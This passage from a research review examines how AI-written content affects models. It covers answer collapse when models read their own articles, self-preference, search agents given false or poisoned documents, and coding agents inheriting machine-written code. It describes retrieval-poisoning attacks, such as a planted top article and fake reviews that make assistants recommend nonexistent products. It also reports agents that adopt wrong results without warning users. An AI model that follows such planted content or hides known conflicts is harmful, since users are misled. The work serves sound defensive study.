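- *Replace One* swaps a single original document for an article in each round, and runs for 20 rounds. The originals are gone about halfway through.
- *Search* adds one article per round to a searchable pool that keeps all the originals, and runs for 30 rounds. The model reads the ten passages that best match the question, so the articles have to compete for a place.

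The researchers removed web addresses and shuffled the documents in every round, so a site's reputation or a document's position should not affect the results much.

### What counts as collapse

An entity question has collapsed if all ten answers in a round name exactly the same entities. Editorial answers don't have lists of entities to compare, so GPT-5.2 checks 10 of the 45 possible pairs of answers, and the question has collapsed if the two answers in every checked pair are paraphrases of each other. This check is slightly lenient because, if one answer differs from the other nine, there is about an 8% chance that none of the checked pairs includes it.

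The table shows the share of questions that had collapsed in the first round, before there were any self-authored documents, and in the last round. GPT-5.2 Chat is the version ChatGPT used at the time.

| Design | Model | Entity questions, first → last round | Editorial questions, first → last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3.0% → 88.1% | 29.8% → 91.2% |
| Replace One | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3.0% → 88.1% | 21.1% → 94.7% |
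| Search | GPT-5.2 Chat | 2.0% → 77.2% | 31.6% → 75.4% |
| Replace One | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.3% → 80.0% | 6.7% → 68.9% |
| Replace One | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.7% → 91.7% | 11.1% → 97.8% |
| Search, larger set of questions | GPT-5.2 | 7.0% → 73.9% | 7.8% → 83.3% |

Over all 1,528 simulations, the collapsed share rose from about 8% to 79.6%. About two thirds of the simulations used the Search design, the most realistic of the three, so the overall figure doesn't depend on the harsher replacement designs. Small differences between rows mean little, because the first-round figures in the first two rows differ by almost nine points even though both rows use the same 57 editorial questions and starting documents.

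Collapse also looks more common in the last round than across the simulation as a whole. With Gemini 3 Pro, 80% of entity questions had collapsed at the end, but only 44% of all rounds were collapsed. In the larger Search runs, the researchers stopped a simulation once all sampled pairs had matched for four rounds in a row, so those answers could not diverge again. Stopping early may raise the final figures a little, but it can't explain a rise this large, and the control runs without self-authored documents did not collapse.

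### One question through the rounds

Druck and Smith ran Replace One on the question about the best Twitch streamers, starting from the six pages that had produced ten different answers. By round 5, when four of the six documents should have been the model's own writing, every streamer appeared either in all ten answers or in none. xQc, who had been in half of the original answers, was now in all ten, and Ninja, who had appeared often, was in none. The answers stayed this uniform for the rest of the simulation.

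Luck partly determined which streamers stayed on the list, and different ones survived in each of nine separate runs of the question. Being popular at the start helps, but across the entity questions, between 7% and 10% of the entities that appeared in every first-round answer had disappeared by the end. One of them was the game Half-Life, in a simulation about the best video games of all time.

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, works out how chance alone can remove rare items when text is repeatedly regenerated from earlier text. The theory concerns simple word-sequence models, but the arithmetic also applies to lists of streamers. If an item appears with frequency p, the probability that it is missing from M new samples is

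(1 − p)^M

A streamer who appears in 20% of answers has an 11% chance of being missing from all ten new articles, or an 80% chance if there is only one. The streamer's expected frequency stays the same, but random changes accumulate over the rounds. If the new articles replace all the old ones, a streamer missing from every new article is lost permanently.

However, chance alone would be too slow to produce these results. Suppose each answer mentioned a streamer with probability p, the share of documents that name that streamer. Under full replacement, the average value of p(1 − p), a measure of how much the answers vary, would be multiplied by 1 − 1/M each round, where M is the number of articles. With ten articles, 90% of the variation would be left after one replacement and 39% after nine. In the actual Replace All simulation, 28.7% of entity questions had collapsed completely after a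 single replacement.

One reason is that the models don't mention items in proportion to how many documents name them. Druck and Smith found that an item usually appears in a larger share of the answers than of the documents, and that once about five of ten documents name it, its share of the answers hardly rises further. Items that are merely common in the documents therefore soon appear in every answer. This amplification doesn't require a model to favour its own writing, because it would also occur with ten pages written by people.

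### Why one article has so much influence

In Replace One, 22.8% of entity questions had collapsed after just one self-authored article, nearly as many as the 28.7% under full replacement. For editorial questions, the figures were 50.9% and 64.9%. Amplification can't easily explain this early collapse, because the article came from an answer based on the original documents, so there had been no real feedback loop yet. Much of the collapse therefore seems to come from one very influential document.

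To find out why, Druck and Smith looked at which documents GPT-5.2 Chat cited in that round. The citation rate was 38.9% for self-authored articles, 9.4% for original pages that a detector classed as AI-generated, and 7.4% for human-written pages. So self-authorship made a far larger difference than machine authorship in general, which had little effect.

Quality scores account for only about five or six points of the 31.5-point gap in citation rate between self-authored articles and human-written pages. GPT-5.2 scored every document from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, and the self-authored articles scored higher on most of them, with the largest gap (1.23 points) on how directly they answered the question. Among documents with full marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the citation rate was still 38.2% for the 75 self-authored articles, against 13.3% for the 118 human-written pages.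 In a regression that included all eight scores, self-authorship added 26 percentage points to the citation rate.

Using a model as the judge is reasonable here because a model also chooses what to cite. But two documents can both score 5 out of 5 for directness and still differ in how well they fit the question. The self-authored articles had an unusual advantage because each expanded an answer to the exact question the model was about to answer again.

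In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 two passages with the same correct answer and asked each model which one it had mainly used. When the machine passages were paraphrases of human ones, neither model showed much preference for its own. When a model wrote the passages directly from the question and its answer, GPT-3.5 chose them 86% of the time on one dataset and 75% on another, while Llama 2 chose them only 38% and 57% of the time. The test used just 100 passages and the models are old, but it suggests that a close fit to the question could produce much of what looks like self-preference, at least in some models.

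In Druck and Smith's Search design, retrieving smaller passages led to less collapse. They take this as support for the idea that self-authored articles are influential because they give a direct and complete answer, which a short excerpt may not.

### Do models favour their own text?

Druck and Smith think the remaining gap suggests self-bias, though they can't tell whether the articles' style or content causes it. Other recent work offers little evidence that models strongly prefer their own style.

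The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which five language models chose between human and machine descriptions of the same products, scientific papers and films. The same five models had written the machine descriptions. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of these choices with the formula

y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ[i = j] + e_ij

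Here y_ij is how often model j chose model i's text over the human text, μ is the overall average, a_i is the general appeal of model i's writing, b_j is model j's general tendency to choose machine text, and e_ij is noise. γ applies only when a model judges its own text, so it measures self-preference.

The models' estimated extra preference for their own text, γ, was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so the analysis detected no clear effect. Their preference for machine text in general was far larger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The result covers only models from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, although anyone can repeat the analysis from the public data.

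When models grade answers, most of their apparent preference for their own may come from difficulty telling which answer is better. To test this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took cases where a model preferred its own answer to a better one, and replaced its answer with an equally poor one from another model. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference remained. Some self-preference was still genuine. On one set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers by 20 points more than it favoured other models' wrong answers.

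Neither of these studies quite matches RAG collapse, where the article contains both the model's own answer and its wording. Żatuchin points out that an older experiment, in which models did seem to favour passages they had written, couldn't separate the two. Each passage restated what the model already believed, so the model may have favoured it either for being its own text or for agreeing with it. Druck and Smith's citation test has the same problem.

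Author labels can be ruled out as a cause. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models favoured whichever identity the researchers assigned to them, true or false. But Druck and Smith's documents had no author labels, so the model had no stated identity to favour.

For factual questions, who wrote the retrieved text seems to matter little as long as it contains the answer. In *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) gave four models fourteen versions of the same Wikipedia pages, including paraphrases, summaries and extracts. Accuracy depended mainly on whether a version still contained the correct answer, and the models showed no preference for versions written by a language model. Questions about the best streamers have no single correct answer, so other influences may matter more.

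An experiment with four kinds of article could separate the effects of style and content. Models A and B would each write articles giving A's answer and articles giving B's answer. If model A mostly cites articles that give its own answer, regardless of which model wrote them, the cause is content. If it mostly cites articles it wrote, regardless of the answer they give, the cause is style. If it cites all four kinds about equally often and far more than the original pages, the likely cause is that they all answer the question directly. This last explanation seems the most likely from the evidence so far, perhaps combined with a preference for articles that agree with the model's answer.

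Repetition may matter more in later rounds, when several documents contain the same answer. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that paraphrased repetitions can override what a model learned in training, and that redundant documents can outweigh varied ones. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) finds that repeating a claim from sources with low credibility can make models prefer it to a claim from a more credible source. These results help explain why the answers rarely recover, but they don't explain the effect of the first article.

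### Would this happen in a live search engine?

The simulations leave out several things that could slow or prevent collapse, including new human pages published as the articles accumulate and any selection of which articles to publish. Riis's theory suggests that the text loses its richer structure if publishers put out whatever the models generate, but keeps some of it if they select for quality or novelty.

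The instruction not to change the answer is also artificial. A person who asks ChatGPT for the best restaurants and then writes an article would probably add a favourite or remove a place that has closed. Even such small changes would keep bringing variety back. But many low-budget websites may publish a model's answer almost unchanged, and the simulation represents those fairly well.

A model also has to find a page it wrote before that page can influence its output, but both replacement designs gave the model the articles directly. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected 468,037 citations from three AI search tools over 90 days, then reran the questions to see what each tool had retrieved. ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had returned. Pages that closely matched the questions in meaning did better, which would help an article written to answer one of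 those questions. But among pages of the same website, measurable page features explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations, compared with 32% for whether and how its search retrieved the pages.

The retrieved pages also change quickly. Chen and Koudas found that, among pages on the same site, ChatGPT's citation counts for two-week periods shared 40% of their variation when the periods were two weeks apart, but only 14% when they were ten weeks apart. This turnover might remove a self-authored page before it could shape many later answers, or it might bring in new self-authored pages. ChatGPT's answers also rely partly on memory, since 46% of its brand mentions had no supporting page. Druck and Smith told their models to answer from the documents, which probably gave the documents more influence than they have in a live product.

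Druck and Smith work for Graphite, which sells services that help companies appear in search results and AI answers. A finding that one page can sway an AI system's answers is good for that business. But they released their raw data and rejected several set-ups that had produced faster collapse, such as feeding back the raw answers instead of articles. They ran most questions only once, so the average collapse rates are more reliable than the result for any particular question. The simulations are good evidence that collapse can happen, but they don't show that it is happening now or how long it would take.

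### Several models sharing one pool

On the real web, a model also reads what other models have written. *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with three small models, Llama 3.1 8B from the United States, DeepSeek 7B from China and Mistral 7B from France. The models shared a pool of text that started with 20 positive, neutral and negative posts about cryptocurrencies. At each of 60 steps, every model read a random half of the pool, wrote 40 one-sentence answers about the future of Bitcoin and added one of them to the pool. Machine-written posts outnumbered the originals by the seventh step and made up 90% of the pool by the end.

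To measure how far apart the models were, the researchers turned each answer into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the 40 lists for each model. If X_i is the average for model i, the distance between two models is

D_ij = ‖X_i − X_j‖

They combined all the distances into one number, the Frobenius norm, by squaring every entry of the table D, adding the squares and taking the square root. The norm fell from over 20 to around 5. If the three models were equally far apart, the distance between any two fell from about 8 to about 2.

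At the start, Llama wrote about a stable Bitcoin price of around $30,000 and DeepSeek about companies such as PayPal and Tesla. By the end, all three models wrote in nearly the same words that Bitcoin faced growing adoption, institutional integration, regulatory decisions and market volatility. Each model's own 40 answers had also become almost identical to one another.

Wang and colleagues support this result with a mathematical argument about a simpler system. Each model is a mixture of the same fixed bell curves, and the models differ only in the weight they give to each curve. At step t, a model draws k points from the shared pool and moves its weights a small distance α towards each point. On average, its new weights are (1 − α)^k times its old weights plus a term that depends on the pool. That term is the same for every model, so it cancels when we subtract one model's weights from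 another's:

expected gap at step t + 1 ≈ (1 − α)^k × gap at step t

The researchers set α to 1/k. As k grows, (1 − 1/k)^k approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, so the expected gap shrinks by about 63% at each step.

The proof sketch then moves from an expected gap of zero to an expected gap *size* of zero without justifying the step. Gaps of +0.3 and −0.3 average zero, but their average size is 0.3. The conclusion is probably still right, because each model reads more points at every step and the random differences between their samples should fade.

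A more important limitation is that the argument hardly depends on machine-written text. The pool's contribution cancels out regardless of what the pool contains, so the models would also converge if they kept reading the same human posts. The argument explains agreement between models that read the same material, which is different from a loss of variety within each model. The experiment has a similar weakness, because the models read 10 posts each at the start and about 100 by the end, and larger random samples from one pool resemble each other more closely. A parallel run with 180 extra human posts would show how much of the convergence comes from the machine text.

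### Authorship and the machine-written share

Ordinary machine-written pages did not produce collapse on their own, which is the most important result for designing a projected environment. In Druck and Smith's Replace One test, 39.7% of the starting documents for entity questions were AI-generated, yet only about 3% of those questions started out collapsed. One self-authored article, making up 10 to 20% of the documents, raised the collapsed share to 22.8%.

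Two environments with the same 40% machine-written share could therefore give very different results, depending on whose answers the machine-written pages contain. An experiment that reports only that share leaves out how many of the pages come from the tested model's own answers, which may matter more. A designer could keep the machine-written share at 40% and vary this number, for example none, one, two or four out of ten. At each step, a matching run should use articles that another model wrote to answer the same question.

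Ordinary machine text may still have narrowed the answers to many questions, though it can have caused complete collapse in very few, because only 3% of questions started out collapsed. Druck and Smith did not test the effect of continually adding more of this text. They also couldn't tell which of the starting pages were self-authored, so nobody knows how many self-authored pages would be realistic for today's web.

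Pages based on other models' answers may have a similar effect if those answers are alike. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites several studies in which different model families' outputs increasingly resemble one another. A study described in the University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) found that chatbots expose people to a much narrower range of knowledge than a basic web search. If Claude and GPT-5.2 recommend mostly the same restaurants, an article based on Claude's answer will repeat much of what GPT-5.2 would have written anyway. Measuring how closely each page matches the tested model's first answers may then be more useful than recording which model wrote it. This would also cover articles that people write themselves after asking a chatbot what to include, which no AI-text detector would flag.

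## How do search agents behave when their sources are synthetic and unreliable?

In most of the experiments described so far, a model received one set of documents for each question and had to answer from them. A search agent reads the first results, writes a new query, and repeats this until it answers. It can therefore recover from bad results or be misled further by them, and recent tests have found both.

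### Why an agent needs an environment that responds

An agent's later queries seem to depend on what it has already read, so nobody can choose all of its documents in advance. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 14.44 million requests that agents sent to a search service for researchers. In sessions with several queries, an average of 54% of the new words in a query had appeared in documents from earlier searches. The average was 78% when the agent was narrowing its query. Ning, Long and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the documents prompted the new words, and some overlap is inevitable when both are about the same topic. Almost half of all sessions had only one query, which makes them much like ordinary RAG.

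One way to give an agent a responsive environment is to build a fixed collection of documents for it to search. This is realistic, but the designer can't decide what the agent will see. If 10% of the documents are false, one agent may never encounter them while another encounters them repeatedly.

The other way is to generate each search result on demand. *SearchGym* (2026) describes an earlier system, ZeroSearch, that makes training agents cheaper by using a language model as the search engine. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a model that simulates several kinds of tool, including web search. Its simulated results are graded against real ones for accuracy, plausible ranking and consistency with earlier results. These systems are meant to behave like a normal search engine, whereas a stress test uses the same technique to make the results worse by a chosen amount.

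### How DeepStress works

*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaces an agent's search tool with a language model, Gemma-4-31B, that writes one document of about 100 words for every query. The designer sets separate probabilities that the document looks trustworthy, is relevant and is true. For each search, the software draws a yes or no for each property and puts matching instructions in Gemma's prompt.

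- True documents draw on the evidence that comes with the question set. For false ones, the prompt asks for severe factual errors. In one example, Debussy becomes a 17th-century composer who wrote only for the harpsichord.
- Untrustworthy documents carry the address of a known fake or misleading website and read like clickbait, though their facts can be correct.
- Irrelevant documents answer a different question from the same set.

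The researchers lowered one property at a time to 50% or 0% and kept the other two at 100%, which made seven settings including the undamaged baseline. In each setting, they tested twelve systems on 200 questions from HotpotQA, which combine a few facts from Wikipedia, and 200 much harder ones from BrowseComp-Plus. This made 33,600 runs in all, each with a limit of 100 searches. Six of the systems were GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, each at three levels of reasoning effort. The other six were small open agents with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

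People checked 50 of the generated documents. Their judgements matched the intended label 96.4% of the time for trustworthiness and 85.5% for truth. Most of the mismatches on truth involved documents that were meant to be true, where people reported errors in 13 of 69 judgements. The "100% true" setting may therefore contain a fair number of mistakes.

### What the agents did in each setting

The table averages the published results over the twelve systems. "No answer" includes runs in which the agent said it didn't know, reached the search limit or didn't answer in the required format.

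| Setting | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents good | 65.8% | 19.3% | 14.9% |
| Half look untrustworthy | 64.7% | 19.2% | 16.1% |
| All look untrustworthy | 56.8% | 18.7% | 24.5% |
| Half irrelevant | 58.3% | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| All irrelevant | 17.7% | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Half false | 47.5% | 31.0% | 21.5% |
| All false | 17.1% | 49.4% | 33.5% |

False documents reduced accuracy more than irrelevant ones, especially when they made up half the total. Accuracy was about 58% with half the documents irrelevant and about 47% with half of them false. If it had fallen in a straight line from the baseline to zero quality, it would have been about 41% in both cases. An agent can usually tell that a page is off topic and search again, but a false page looks like an answer. The agents had some chance of spotting the errors, because the true documents all drew on the same evidence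 and the false ones often contradicted each other.

Nearly all correct answers in the "all false" setting came from memory. Accuracy there was 34% on HotpotQA but only 0.3% on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5-mini at medium effort answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with only false documents to read, and 65.5% when it had no search tool. HotpotQA therefore overstates how well agents cope with false sources. Rousseau and colleagues recommend using it only alongside a run without search.

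Agents responded to untrustworthy pages in very different ways. Search-R1, an open agent with 7 billion parameters, hardly reacted, and its accuracy fell only from 80.2% to 79.0%. The accuracy of GPT-5-mini at high effort fell from 63.2% to 33.0%, mostly because it kept searching for something better until it hit the search limit, which happened in 62.7% of runs.

Search-R1's apparent advantage here comes only from the test's design. The untrustworthy pages were all relevant and meant to be true, and the false pages all looked respectable. A page's appearance was therefore no guide to its accuracy, and judging sources by it could only make an agent do worse. When the documents were false, Search-R1 answered wrongly 89.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for GPT-5-mini at high effort.

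The simulator also matches pages to the topic of a query but not to the
quality of source requested. When pages looked untrustworthy, the GPT systems and one of the open agents, DR-Tulu, more often named a particular website in their queries. On the real web, searching for a government site may well return one. In DeepStress, with trustworthiness at 0%, any query returns another untrustworthy site. The test therefore probably underestimates agents that search carefully.

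### The reliability-aware score

An agent that admits it doesn't know is better than one that repeats a false claim, but plain accuracy counts both as failures. Rousseau and colleagues therefore propose a reliability-aware score, or RAS. Let T, R and F be the fractions of documents that were trustworthy, relevant and true. The reliability of the evidence is

ρ = T × R × F

and each run scores

- 1 if the answer is correct
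- 1 − ρ if the agent says it doesn't know or reaches the search limit
- 0 if the answer is wrong or incorrectly formatted.

If half the documents are false but all are otherwise good, ρ is 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so declining to answer earns half a point. Here, GPT-5-mini at low effort was correct in 55.0% of runs and declined in 26.2%, for an RAS of 0.550 + 0.262 × 0.5 = 0.68. Search-R1 was correct in 51.0% and never declined, so its RAS is 0.51. GPT-5-mini therefore leads by 17 points in RAS, compared with 4 points in accuracy.

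The outcome rates in the table above are a safer guide to how an agent would perform than the score is. The score gives an agent that runs 100 fruitless searches as much credit as one that gives up after two. When every page looks untrustworthy, ρ is zero, so refusing to answer earns the full score even though the pages are accurate. Some of the published averages also don't match the published outcomes. For GPT-5-mini at low effort, averaged over the three settings at 0%, the formula gives 0.78 but the paper lists 0.90.

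### Invented worlds with one false article on top

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) had GPT-5 write four small fictional webs in advance, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. The laws, companies and court cases in them don't exist, so a model can't have learned about them in training. As a further check, the researchers removed every question that GPT-5 answered correctly without searching in at least two of four attempts. Six models each answered the remaining 587 questions ten times in each of two conditions.

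In the standard condition, the agent searches the articles normally. In the adversarial condition, the first search also returns one false article as the top result, but all the other articles remain available. For instance, at least four articles list the maximum fine under a fictional law as $2.5 million, while the false article lists it as $8.7 million.

| Model | Standard | With one false article on top |
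|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The other two models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right in either condition. All six are from 2025 or earlier.

The agents barely searched more in the adversarial condition than in the standard one. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 tool calls, up from 6.45, though it was allowed up to 100 rounds. In DeepStress, by contrast, the average cost of a run, which counts both text and searches, nearly doubled when document quality fell from 100% to 0%. This is probably because the false article offers a complete and plausible answer, so the agent has no reason to continue, whereas a page about the wrong topic leaves the question unanswered. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still gave the false figure.

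The questions were answerable, since people using the same search tool got 98% right in the standard condition and 93% in the adversarial one. This check covered only 50 questions, and participants apparently answered each one in both conditions, so remembering their first attempt may have helped the second time. But the 75-point gap between people and GPT-5 is too large for that to explain.

Shah and Ozgur did not test a false article further down the list or a true one inserted at the top. Their experiment shows that inserting a false article at the top is enough to mislead the models, but not how much of the effect comes from the article's position.

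### Newer models and product recommendations

Newer models are also easy to mislead when every search returns the same error. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) let 14 models search the live web and rewrote the results so that they all supported one plausible wrong answer. The agents adopted that answer 68.0% of the time on average. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 did so about half the time on a smaller set of questions. These four switched to the wrong answer 33 to 40% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching.

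Unlike the agents in Shah and Ozgur's test, many of these agents searched again when the results were wrong. That couldn't help much, because each search returned the same error. It is also reasonable to trust several agreeing sources over one's memory, particularly for facts that change. It is harder to defend how rarely the agents warned users. Across the tests of web search and of a tool that runs code, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted a wrong result included a warning, although some agents had noted the conflict in their reasoning.

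*One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) presents FORGE, a benchmark that measures how often a model recommends a product that doesn't exist. It covers 225 products, with ten saved search results for each, some of which the researchers altered to mention a fictional product. The models can't search again, so FORGE tests retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) rather than agents. When the top three results were altered, the twelve models recommended the fictional product in 13.3% to 73.8% of cases. When only the first result was altered, the rate was 27% for the two most easily misled models. A single altered page lower down had little effect. In 275 checks with unaltered pages, no model recommended a fictional product.

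Models were misled least in markets they already knew, with an average rate of 23% for phones and computers compared with 82% for restaurants. This fits with the HotpotQA results, where the models' own knowledge also protected them from false documents. Tests in invented worlds, which models know nothing about, may therefore exaggerate the danger for familiar subjects.

Asking models to be careful doesn't reliably help. In FORGE, an instruction to be cautious about unfamiliar brands raised the average rate by 10.5 percentage points. Yang and colleagues told models to check conflicting results through further searches, which only lowered adoption from 75.4% to 70.0% across six models. The prompt in Shah and Ozgur's test already told agents to be sceptical and compare sources.

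### Machine-written does not mean false

In DeepStress and *Synthetic Web*, machines wrote all the documents in both the good and the bad conditions. GPT-5's accuracy in *Synthetic Web* fell from 65.1% to 18.2% because of one prominent false article. These results therefore don't show what will happen when machines write most of the web.

False pages don't have to be machine-written. FORGE's main test made small changes to ordinary webpages, many of which people presumably wrote. Accurate documents can also mislead search agents. In *Lazy Grounding* (2026), adding such documents about a similar but different question lowered the agents' accuracy by an average of 5.9 percentage points.

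For the web as a whole, Dolezal and colleagues found no clear link between AI text and false claims. A designer therefore has to forecast the share of machine-written pages and the share of false pages separately. If p is the machine-written share of pages, m the share of machine-written pages that are false and h the share of human pages that are false, then

share of all pages that are false = p × m + (1 − p) × h

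If machine-written and human-written pages are equally likely to be false, increasing the share of machine-written pages doesn't change the overall share of false pages. Suppose instead that 10% of machine-written pages are false, compared with 5% of human-written pages. If the machine-written share rises from 24% to 37%, the stock-flow projection for 2028, the overall share of false pages rises only from 6.2% to 6.9%.

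### What stress tests add to a forecast

These tests estimate how much damage false sources do once an agent sees them. To get a forecast, a designer also needs to know how often that will happen. If q is the fraction of questions for which a convincing false article appears first, and the results for GPT-5 carry over, then

expected accuracy = 65.1% − q × 46.9 points

Accuracy drops by half a point when q is 1% and by nearly five points when q is 10%. None of these experiments measures q. Shah and Ozgur set it to 0 or 100%, and DeepStress uses 0, 50 and 100% because those levels cover the extremes at a manageable cost.

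DeepStress and *Synthetic Web* also skip the step in which a search engine decides what to show. They give the agent the bad document whenever the setting calls for it, so they can't measure how often a search engine would have filtered it out. In Yu and colleagues' tests, misleading pages did little harm largely because the ranker rarely returned them.

There is some evidence that q is above zero for shopping questions. Luo and Chen cite a Chinese television investigation from March 2026, which found companies posting fake reviews that made AI assistants recommend an invented brand within hours. This doesn't show how often it happens. Cheap text generation could make such fake reviews more common even if ordinary machine-written pages are as accurate as human ones. q would then rise faster than the formula for p, m and h suggests.

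Stress tests are most useful for comparing agents and finding out why they fail. DeepStress can distinguish an agent that ignores irrelevant pages from one that believes false ones, and fictional worlds prevent agents from hiding this difference by answering from memory. These comparisons may not hold exactly in real use, since an agent that recognises an artificial test may behave differently during it.

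Researchers could turn DeepStress into a projection without much redesign. They would collect the pages that real agents retrieve, have people check them, and use the results to set the three probabilities for each type of question. They would also need to record how often the problems occur together. If junk sites contain false information more often than respectable ones, as seems likely, the simulator should draw trustworthiness and truth jointly. Judging sources by their appearance would then help an agent.

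## How do coding agents perform in codebases written by machines?

Coding agents do somewhat worse when they build on earlier agents' changes than on people's. In the experiment that examined the causes most closely, nearly all of the drop in performance came from earlier changes that didn't work. Results conflict on whether agents still do worse when the earlier agents' code passes its tests. The experiments also compare only two versions of a codebase at a time, so they can't show how performance changes as the share of machine-written code rises.

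### Why code is harder to seed than a search index

A designer can add an AI-written page to a search index without changing any other page, but replacing one function in a codebase can break many others, because they rely on it having a certain name, accepting certain inputs and failing in certain ways. Machine-written replacements therefore have to pass the project's tests, though those tests check only some of the behaviour that the rest of the code relies on.

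A line count is also a poor guide to how much machine-written code an agent will encounter in a given task. Suppose machines rewrote a quarter of a project's functions and a task involves five functions. If the rewritten functions are scattered at random, the chance that the task involves none of them is 0.75^5, or about 24%. If machines instead rewrote a quarter of the modules completely, and each task stays within one module, 75% of tasks involve no machine-written code and 25% involve only machine-written code.

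Trivedi and Schmitt, who compared clean and messy versions of the same projects, dealt with this by choosing main tasks that each pass through code where the two versions differ most. The task descriptions name no files or functions, so the agent has to find the relevant code itself. The hidden tests use only the program's public interface, so they work on both versions.

Comparing two versions of one project, one with a lot of AI code and one with little, is much fairer than comparing different projects. Different projects would be much easier to compare, but they vary in too many other ways. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that differences between repositories account for about two fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests take to resolve.

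### The same task from two histories

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds such a comparison from the histories of 50 Python projects. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three real changes, such as a bug fix followed by two new features. An agent makes the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. The instructions, model and tests are the same both times, and every task starts in a fresh session, so only the code differs.

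One sequence of tasks comes from python_unidiff, a library that reads lists of differences between files. The first task was to add a helper that accepts such a list as a string. The developers wrapped the string in an object that behaves like an open file. The agent, Claude Code running a DeepSeek model, split the string into lines, which removed the line endings and caused it to fail the hidden tests. The second task was to make the library's main class accept strings too. The agent passed when it started from the developers' code and used their wrapper, but failed again when it started from its own code and reused the line-splitting method. The pass shows that the second task was not simply too hard for the agent.

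Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 such pairs of runs. Agents' solve rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they worked from their own history (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the rate was 1.8 points higher in the own-history runs, so ordinary variation between runs doesn't explain the loss. The loss grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

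| State of the agent's own starting code | Pairs | Change in new tasks solved | New task solved and earlier tests pass (developers' history → own history) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | −5.6 points | 33.6% → 19.6% |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 points | 23.7% → 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | 54.3% → 56.6% |

When the rows are weighted by their number of pairs, about 5.1 of the 5.6 points come from cases where the inherited code was already failing tests. The gap in the last column is larger partly by definition, because an agent that inherits a failure has to fix something it wasn't asked to fix.

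Two thirds of the starting points had such failures. That is probably more than in a real project, because many projects run their tests before accepting a change, whereas these agents never saw the hidden tests. In 28% of the failing cases, the agent had produced no valid change, so the next task started from code with a missing feature rather than a badly written one.

Agents showed no measurable disadvantage when the inherited code passed all earlier tests. The 95% interval for the difference in new tasks solved was −4.0 to +1.1 points, so a small loss is still possible. The result covers at most two earlier changes, in mostly small projects (median 1,744 lines).

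Two versions of a codebase can pass the same tests without being interchangeable. In parse_crontab, a library for reading job schedules, the agent had to make the code work under Python 3. The developers redefined an outdated name, `xrange`, for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for this task and the next. But later commits from the project's real history used `xrange` again, and 8 of 10 tests failed in the agent's version during an unrelated task. Replaying history partly caused these failures, since a developer working in the agent's version would probably have noticed the missing name and written the new code differently.

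### When both versions pass their tests

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found a loss even when the machine-written code worked. Their method, CodeThread, turns an ordinary benchmark task into two steps:

1. The researchers empty the functions that the first step covers, keeping their names and inputs.
2. An agent fills them in again from a description.
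3. The new version counts only if it passes the tests that the original code passed and doesn't already solve the benchmark task.
4. The agent attempts the benchmark task twice, once from the human version and once from the refilled one.

Agents did worse on the machine-written version in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer tasks from professional codebases. Over the 406 tasks on which all four models could be compared, the average drop was 5.5 points. GLM 4.7 lost 9.6 points, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax M2.5 lost 6.2 each, and GPT-5 lost nothing.

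Tasks were more likely to fail when the agent's code for the first step handled errors or bad input differently from the human version. For example, an agent's function might return an empty value where the original raised an error. Among tasks that an agent solved from only one of the two versions, such a change multiplied the odds that it was the human version by 1.8. Standard measures of the first step's complexity and length did not predict which tasks would fail. A judge model linked only 20.6% of the failures it examined to a change in handling errors or bad input, so most of the loss remains unexplained.

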